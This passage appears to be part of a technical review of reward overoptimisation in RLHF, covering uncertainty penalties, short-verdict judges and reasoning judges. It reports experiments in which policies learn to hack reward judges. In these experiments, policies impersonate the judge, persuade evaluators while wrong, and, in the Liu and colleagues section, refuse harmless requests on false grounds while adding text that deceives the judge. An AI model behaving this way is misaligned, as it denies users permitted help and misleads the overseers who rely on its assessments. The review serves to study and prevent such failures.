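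Their guarantee assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance and a mean of zero, which rules out consistent biases. If the limits on how far the two policies can move are suitably matched, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up at or below the starting policy's true reward. This doesn't imply a higher average reward. The proof also uses a limit on squared distance instead of the logarithmic penalty above.

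In the experiment with the ten heads, the policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. The variance-aware runs were more reliable. Only 5% fell below the starting policy, compared with 29% for ordinary PPO, and the variance of gold reward across runs was 0.012 rather than 0.076. Average gold reward was 0.34 for the variance-aware version and 0.31 for ordinary PPO, a difference that was not statistically significant.

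In six further experiments with larger policies, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for a range of plausible scores. They trained on a random score from the range and treated the midpoint as the true score. The variance-aware method again reduced spread and risk, but every error was random noise of known size. Banerjee and colleagues compare the final policies but don't report how gold reward changes during training, so their results don't show whether the method delays or removes a peak.

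### Keeping to responses like the training data

Dai and colleagues assess uncertainty token by token. Their reward model keeps its original language-model head alongside the scoring head, and they train the language-model head to predict each next token in the preference data. If that head gives a token in a response a probability below 1 in 10,000, they treat the token as unsupported, meaning that the reward model was trained on too little similar text to score the response reliably.

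Dai and colleagues apply the penalty through PPO's value function, which they train to predict −15, lower than any real reward, after an unsupported token. The policy then learns to avoid such tokens. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy chooses only from among them. Dai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the method leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. GRPO has no value function, so the method would need changes to work with it.

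Dai and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies and finished higher than under any alternative. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including four-member ensembles that used the minimum reward or a variance penalty. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under ordinary PPO when overoptimisation set in, but stayed low under the new method. Gold reward also kept rising when they flipped 15% of the labels, though it was lower overall.

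In a test without a gold reward model, a proxy was trained on an existing preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared checkpoints from steps 79 and 158. The starting policy had an Elo rating of 1178.

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| Behaviour-supported | 1225 | 1254 |

Two checkpoints can't show where a peak lies, but the ratings agree with the gold curves.

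### The same response under four penalties

A KL penalty measures how far a response is from what the starting policy would write, but it does not directly measure whether the reward model can judge that response. Suppose the starting model nearly always answers the bread question with a full page, while the preference data, which come from another source, contain thousands of short, correct answers that people liked. During training, the policy learns to write a correct three-sentence answer, which becomes e²⁰ times as likely as it was at the start. The reward model scores this answer 1.8 and the usual page 1.2. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

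| Method | What it measures | Penalty | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.05 | 20 nats from the starting model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| U subtracted, b = 3 | √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) of 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.68 |
| Variance-aware | σ² of 0.02, times 20 nats | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Behaviour-supported | No unsupported tokens | 0 | 1.80 |

If the usual page has almost no penalty, only the KL penalty makes the short answer score lower than the page. Gleave and Irving (2022) warned of this problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, especially for tasks that differ greatly from the pretraining text. The variance-aware method also depends on distance from the starting model, but much less when the heads agree. A KL penalty can also fail in the opposite direction, because it doesn't lower the reward for a response that the starting model writes often but the preference data never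 covered.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with KL penalties of several strengths. With their method, gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall in the KL-penalised runs. A KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so it restricts safe and risky changes to the policy alike. But their method's advantage should shrink when the preference data come from the starting policy, because the reward model is then least uncertain on the responses that policy usually writes.

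### When the model is confidently wrong

All three methods assume that the reward model is more likely to be wrong where it is uncertain. Gleave and Irving tested that assumption before any of these methods existed. They built ensembles of reward models by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, each with a new random output layer. They then trained a separate model on all the human comparisons of Reddit summaries and drew new labels from its predictions, so they knew the true probability of each preference and could compare it with the ensemble's estimate.

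The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, so disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the errors' ranks. Larger models and larger ensembles helped modestly. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good overall calibration doesn't show that a reward model's uncertainty estimates can identify its unreliable scores.

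Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same model were too alike, and suggested pretraining several models. The later ensemble experiments with different pretraining seeds support this explanation. Ten heads on one frozen representation can differ even less, so the concern applies particularly to them. But Gleave and Irving's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and they did not optimise a policy. Even if uncertainty is a poor guide to individual responses, its average could still rise as a policy drifts, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

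The closest work to a reply is *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich. It gives each response a range of plausible rewards and counts a prediction as confident when the ranges for two responses don't overlap. If the reward model puts the long bread answer between 1.4 and 2.0 and the short one between −0.3 and 0.7, its preference for the long one counts as confident. If a labeller chose the short one because of the mistake about salt, that prediction would be a confident error.

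In the *RewardUQ* experiments, model size and starting weights mattered most. The paper concludes that most earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. But the experiments measure accuracy and calibration on preference data, not on responses from a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise its reward.

Better estimates of coverage would still miss errors that a reward model learns from its training data, such as the overrating of lists in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. The reward models had seen many lists, and the tokens that begin a list are common, so U and the token test probably wouldn't have flagged them. Disagreement among heads would have helped only if some heads had scored lists lower than others did.

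### What too much caution costs

A strong penalty also blocks real improvements where preference data are sparse. In the two-number example, suppose an answer built on an analogy, at (0, 1), is truly better than the usual answer, at (1, 0), by 0.6, and the reward model scores both correctly. Subtracting U with b = 1 reduces the better answer's lead to 0.33. With b = 3, it falls behind by 0.21, and training steers the policy away from it.

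Zhang and colleagues found b hard to choose in advance. A small value may leave the true weights outside the range AdvPO considers, while a large one can make training so pessimistic that the policy ends up worse. They tried b² at 1, 5, 10 and 15, and chose the value that stopped uncertainty from growing late in training while giving the highest validation reward.

Dai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their token threshold. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well. At 1 in 1,000 the policy improved more slowly, probably because the method blocked some tokens that the reward model could judge. Improvement also slowed at 1 in 10 million, perhaps because the method let through tokens that it should have blocked. A developer therefore can't tell from slow improvement whether to loosen the penalty or tighten it.

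## Using a language model's short verdict as the reward

A penalty for uncertainty steers the policy away from answers that a scalar reward model can't score reliably, but it doesn't make those scores more accurate. A pretrained language model may have learned that salt slows yeast, even if no preference pair covers it. A developer can use that knowledge by prompting the model for a verdict, which a short-verdict judge gives as a single word or number.

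### From a verdict to a number

The simplest reward is 1 if the judge outputs "Yes" and 0 if it outputs "No". But if every answer in a GRPO group gets "Yes", the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. A finer-grained reward uses the probability the judge gives to each possible output.

Suppose a judge has to say whether response A about bread is correct, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, here 0.6. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses the difference between the two logits:

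G = logit(Yes) − logit(No) = log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69

Reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aG + b)))

Wang sets a and b for each judge using answers sampled before training. With a positive a, this rescaling keeps the answers in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores, compressing them near the top. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, differences of 5 and 8 become rewards of 0.993 and 0.9997. GRPO's scaling then magnifies these small gaps, so once every answer's reward is close to 1, training follows small differences in the judge's confidence.

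A judge can also give a mark from 0 to 9, a scale on which every mark is a single digit. The reward is then the expected mark:

0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the judge gives a 50% probability to a mark of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 4, the expected mark is 6.7. A corrected version of the answer might get 60% on 7, 35% on 8 and 5% on 4, which raises the expected mark to 7.2. The most likely mark is 7 in both cases, so the printed mark would usually not show the improvement. The expected mark loses information too, since a certain 5 and an even split between 1 and 9 give the same reward.

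A judge that compares two responses needs another conversion. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, compare each response with a fixed reference response. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the new response, the reward is:

log(p / (1 − p))

This inverts the Bradley–Terry formula, so a probability of 0.82 becomes a score gap of 1.5. The judge doesn't have to follow Bradley–Terry, however. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scalar scores can reproduce.

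Alternatively, the judge can compare every response in a group with all the others, and each response's reward is its win rate. Eight responses make 28 pairs, or 56 verdicts if the judge reads each pair in both orders. The average win rate within a group is always one half, so the average reward can't rise during training, and the developer can't use it to track the policy's progress on the proxy.

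### Knowledge, instructions and reference answers

A verdict uses the language model's original output layer, whereas a scalar reward model adds a new head that is trained only on preference data. *Generative Verifiers* trains the model on problems and solutions, each followed by a question about correctness and the word "Yes" or "No". The same model can still be trained to write solutions.

Pretrained knowledge helps some models more than others. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that chooses between two responses. Before any training for the task, it agreed with the labels on 52% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, where guessing would score 50%. After training on that dataset, it reached 73–74%, about the same as a Bradley–Terry model built on the same Llama. On familiar data, most of the short-verdict judge's accuracy above chance therefore came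 from the labels.

A developer can also stop a judge from rewarding long answers by adding a sentence to its prompt, whereas a scalar model would need new labels and another training run. But the judge's verdict may depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Llama and Mistral judges assess the same computer programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. The judges rejected too many programs under the strict prompt and accepted far too many under the lenient one.

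The prompt can also include a reference answer, so that the judge compares two answers instead of solving the problem itself. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives the judge a reference answer and uses its confidence as the reward in several domains. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong judge of this kind matters most when answers are hard to verify. Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer, and the experiments below show what can happen without one.

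The judge is this flexible because it reads its input as language, and that input includes the policy's response. A response can therefore make claims about its own correctness, or imitate the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems against a judge that reasoned before voting. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. A scalar reward model can also overrate confident text, but its input contains no judging instructions for a response to imitate or contradict.

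### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tested short verdicts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. He fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions. He then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. He gave each judge the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and kept the judge's weights frozen. He ran each of the 12 pairings of policy and judge two to four times.

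Two measures describe how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. AUC (the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives) is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which depends on the acceptance threshold. Wang set that threshold before training, at the score where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

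The false-positive rate starts at different levels for different judges, so Wang measured how far it rose as a fraction of how far it could have risen:

fooled fraction = (rate now − rate at start) / (1 − rate at start)

He called the average over steps 101 to 150 the plateau. The table lists the pairings by the judge's AUC before training. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the smaller policy started at 0.33 accuracy on 200 held-out problems and the larger policy at 0.61.

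| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → late | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
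| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 0.43 |

Averaged over runs, greedy accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing, about one standard error with 200 problems. It stayed flat under the best judge and fell under the weaker ones, but the judges accepted more of the same held-out answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. In this report's terms, the policies were reward hacking from early in training, with no measurable improvement first.

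In a control with the same training recipe but a reward for correct answers, the larger policy gained 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy gained 0.022, and its interval included zero. The judge's reward therefore explains why the larger policy failed to improve when trained on it, but the smaller policy might not have improved within 150 steps under any reward.

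One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the answer with a reward of 0.82. Wang sorted 220 accepted wrong answers by their first error, which was a wrong setup in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent, and in nearly every pairing they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected, so a check for padding or strange symbols would have missed them.

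The results differ when the policy samples its answers at random, as it does during training. Accuracy on the training samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings and then fell. In the four pairings he checked, Wang attributes most of the rise to sharpening, in which a policy's random samples become more like its greedy answer. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, 50 steps raised the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems by 0.23 when sampling, but by only 0.035 with greedy decoding. The policy had hardly learned to solve new problems, although its samples were more often correct. Gao and colleagues averaged gold reward over sampled responses, so on their measure these runs also show a peak and a decline.

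Judges with a higher AUC before training had lower plateaus. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14 that is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Within each family the larger judge held up better, but across families size predicted the plateau poorly. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. A developer can estimate AUC from a few hundred labelled answers before training anything. Wang looked for a better predictor, but the one tested on three new judges did no better than AUC. Three judges are too few to establish which predicts better.

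These results all come from one task, one judge prompt and policies far smaller than those in commercial use. The program that marked answers as right or wrong also made mistakes. Of 300 checked answers that it had marked wrong but the judges had accepted, 5.7% were correct.

### Does the gap between policy and judge set the pace?

Kenton and colleagues explain the speed of hacking differently. They argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, as it would be if a company used last year's model to train this year's. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and their frozen judge was the smaller Flash Lite. The reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that went to a solution. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level, soon passed it and peaked at about 73%, then declined while the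 reward kept rising.

When the team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking began sooner. Weakening the judge also widened the gap, so this result fits the gap explanation but could also be due to the judge's lower ability alone.

Separating the two explanations requires pairings in which the judge's ability and the gap point in opposite directions. Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy. For the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5 3B judge:

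log(0.844 / 0.156) − log(0.33 / 0.67) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40

For the larger policy and the 7B judge, the same calculation gives 1.49. The 3B judge therefore had the larger lead over its policy, so under the gap account it should have taken at least as long to be fooled. But it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. It also reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats, compared with 14 to 16 for the 7B judge. In a second comparison of two policy-judge pairings, the judge with the larger lead was again fooled sooner.

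These results count against the gap account for judges at least as large as the policy, but they don't refute it. Across all 12 pairings, the time until the fooled fraction reached 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC, and neither correlation could be distinguished from zero. The two measures are also hard to separate because, for a given policy, the gap is the log-odds of AUC minus a constant.

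Kenton and colleagues' claim concerns judges weaker than the policy, and Wang has only one pairing near that case. The Qwen3 0.6B judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, while the larger policy solved 61%. With that policy, the judge failed no sooner than the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge. But it failed about twice as fast as the Llama 3B judge, which had almost the same AUC, so AUC doesn't fully explain how quickly judges fail either. Results from two small policies also can't rule out a threshold above which policies find exploits that these two could not.

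Both accounts advise using the best judge available, but they differ on whether a frozen judge that works for today's policy will still work for a stronger one. Wang cites one other study that varied the size of both the policy and the reward model, a submission on creative writing by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov that the conference did not accept. It found that the reward model's size mattered most.

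### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without a reference. DPO then trained it to prefer the accepted answers. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of test answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's acceptance rate did not rise by more than that.

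The low accuracy was deliberate, since Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The reason for doing so lies in a simple identity:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share right × false-negative rate)

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of up to 10. With normal reasoning, the model was right on 76–88% of problems and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. High starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap, though, because the limit rises if accuracy falls during training, as it did under Wang's weaker judges.

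Judges that played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of wrong answers. Training against that panel made the problem worse because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Shared errors also limit ensembles of scalar models, and here they occurred across model families. Wang found less transfer. Errors that fooled his weakest Qwen judge hardly affected a Llama judge, and those that fooled his stronger Qwen judges transferred only partly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward also taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

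Zhou then told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before giving its verdict, with the policy's solution still in view, cut this to 1.2%. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers if its own were independent of the policy's. The 72% acceptance rate means that seeing the policy's solution swayed the judge.

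In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When this version was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change prevented the hacking but didn't teach the policy much.

The remedy in effect has the judge supply its own reference answer, so it works only where the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare two answers. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. Zhou's main setup was also unusually favourable, with a judge that solved 93% of problems and a policy held to 20%.

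When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, only three of the five runs showed hacking. Short verdicts can also improve a policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO against a judge without reference answers raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 75.5%. Rewarding correct answers gave 76.9%, and a random reward gave 72.8%. The comparison stops at 100 steps, so it can't show whether accuracy would have fallen with more training. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, which also used a "Yes" verdict as the reward, the collapse came only after a long rise in accuracy.

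### Scalar and generative models under the same optimisation

None of these experiments shows whether a scalar reward model would have held up better or worse. Mahan and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed sets of pairs. *Generative Verifiers* comes closer to testing optimisation by using best-of-n, where generative models picked correct solutions more often than classifiers that output a numerical score. But its strongest generative models reasoned before giving a verdict, and selecting among a few dozen solutions applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning.

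Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the closest thing to a direct comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on maths problems with known answers. A rule-based program first checked each answer against the reference. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. A language model therefore rechecked every rejected answer against the reference.

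With the program alone, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks reached 55.0%. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been fine-tuned to check answers raised this to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the model for that task improved its accuracy on a fixed test set, but when it was used as a reward, the best result fell to 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply, partly because the policy had learned to give answers as short as a single bracket that the model accepted.

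Huang and colleagues also trained against xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model that gives its judgement directly. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and there was no collapse. They conclude that developers should prefer "discriminative" verifiers to generative ones. However, they use "discriminative" to mean that a model outputs a verdict without reasoning, and they don't describe xVerify as having a scalar head, so it may be closer to a short-verdict judge. xVerify was also twice the size of the model that failed and had different training data. Another fine-tuned model that reasoned scored 60.6% on a second maths dataset, against 58.7% for the program alone.

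The studies described here can't separate the effect of using a verdict from the effects of model size, training data and access to a reference answer, because none of them makes a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same labels, one with a scalar head and the other to give a short verdict. It would then optimise the same policy against each, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and plot the gold reward for both.

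## Letting the judge reason before it scores

Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write out its own answer first. Reasoning judges apply the same idea to tasks with no single right answer. Their reasoning takes extra compute for every response the policy samples, so it needs to make the reward harder to exploit as well as raise the judge's accuracy on a fixed test.

### How a judge learns to reason

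Most reasoning judges start as language models that can already write out a chain of reasoning. One way to train them further is distillation, in which a stronger judge writes its reasoning and verdict for many examples and a smaller judge learns to reproduce that text token by token. *RM-R1* (2025) warns that a judge trained only by distillation often overfits to certain patterns, and adds a second stage of reinforcement learning.

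When a judge is trained with reinforcement learning, it is the policy. It writes several assessments of the same pair of responses, and a program checks each verdict against the label. *S2J* (2025) describes the usual reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses +1 and −1 and trains with GRPO. The two schemes are equivalent under GRPO because it normalises rewards within each group of assessments. If six of eight verdicts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73 under either scheme.

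This reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasoning. Suppose response A about bread is labelled better than response B. The judge earns 1 for picking A, whether it does so because A explains gluten or because A is longer. Nobody has to write example reasoning for this method, but the judge can learn any shortcut that gives the right verdict on the training pairs.

### A gold evaluator that reasons

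Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against both kinds of judge. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which reasoned at length and then gave each response a score from 0 to 9. About 164,000 of these scores served as training data for judges built on Qwen3 models. The short-verdict judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They first learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's reasoning along with its score, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

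1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The reward is 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, the largest possible squared error. If the gold score is 7, a judge that gives 6 earns 0.99 and one that gives 1 earns 0.56. An unusable score earns −1. The GRPO stage mainly fixed the format of the judges' outputs. After distillation, 5–10% were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and GRPO reduced this to under 1%.

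Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They ran GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's expected score as the reward and no KL penalty. The gold evaluator scored each checkpoint on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every short-verdict judge led to severe reward hacking. Most policies ended up with the maximum proxy reward of 9 while their gold reward fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold reward, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty when training the Llama policy with that judge didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

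With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold reward kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, gold reward peaked higher than with the short-verdict judge of the same size, and hacking was less severe, but gold reward still fell as training went on.

The responses show overoptimisation that is not visible in the gold curves for the two larger reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests on false grounds and added text that presented the refusal to the judge as correct. The gold evaluator rewarded these responses. The sudden late rise in gold reward is probably when the policy found this strategy.

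The judge's prompt already included a rule against responses written to manipulate the score, because similar ones had appeared in preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target the new pattern, but the gold evaluator still missed it. GPT-4.1 also missed it when judging Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen-based policies scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy.

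Kenton and colleagues' policy had also learned to deceive a reasoning judge, but in that case the gold reward, which measured whether maths answers were correct, exposed the problem. Huang and colleagues tried a set of simple attacks on models that check maths answers, and all the generative ones were highly vulnerable, whether or not they had been fine-tuned for the task. Reasoning gives a judge more chances to detect a trick, but the judge can still be fooled because it has to read the text that contains the trick.

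### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges one feature at a time. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set, and what happened when policies were trained against that judge. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 here is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Result under the gold evaluator |
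|---|---|---|
| Short verdict, 14B | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| Short verdict, 14B, with criteria written by the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Hacking, worse than with medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
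| Reasoning, 4B, copied high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, copied high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score was a poor guide to how training against it would turn out. Three of the reasoning judges scored about 86, but training against them produced results ranging from reward hacking to steady improvement. The judge with the highest agreement in the table, 89.7, also led to hacking.

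Copying the gold evaluator's reasoning made the largest difference. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than one point of agreement, but gold reward did not keep rising. Giving the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter short-verdict judge the gold evaluator's criteria instead of its reasoning did not stop policies from hacking it. The gold evaluator wrote a separate list of criteria for each instruction, and the judge used these lists both in training and when scoring the policy. The lists did raise an untuned judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9.

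The amount of reasoning also mattered. To make judges that reasoned less, Liu and colleagues ran the gold evaluator at lower effort and kept only the examples on which it reached the same decision as at high effort. The resulting judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium effort, compared with 982 at high effort. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached a high proxy reward sooner, and hacked the judge more severely, than those trained against the medium-effort one.

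A reasoning model without this training did not work well as the judge. With an untuned Qwen3 4B, the proxy reward rose quickly but the gold reward improved only a little. Developers can't assume that switching on a model's reasoning mode will reproduce the rising gold reward curves.

The last variation used 8-billion-parameter judges to compare pairs of responses, and each response's reward was its win rate within its group. The extra comparisons made training take about six times as long. The short-verdict judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Gold reward again collapsed with the short-verdict judge and rose with the reasoning judge. On Arena-Hard, the Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3. It earned these scores by misleading the judge about the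 task and the quality of its own response.

Reasoning judges needed a lot of compute even without pairwise comparison. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the judge and another 32 to train the policy, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### A gold evaluator that gives short verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking on short-story writing. Its gold evaluator was itself a short-verdict judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the winner. On held-out pairs, the evaluator agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

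The gold evaluator then labelled about 21,800 more pairs of stories to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The short-verdict judges learned the labels directly, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with rewards for correct verdicts and no example reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues also doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was mostly right whichever story came first, but they note that GRPO's scaling cancels the bonus.

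The policies trained with online DPO for about 460 steps. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs with contradictory verdicts. Each checkpoint received an Elo rating based on the gold evaluator's comparisons between checkpoints.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a short-verdict judge reached a higher peak score from the gold evaluator.

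| Policy | Judge | Short-verdict lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the set of comparisons. Each row uses one training run per judge, so repeating the training with new random seeds could change some of these results.

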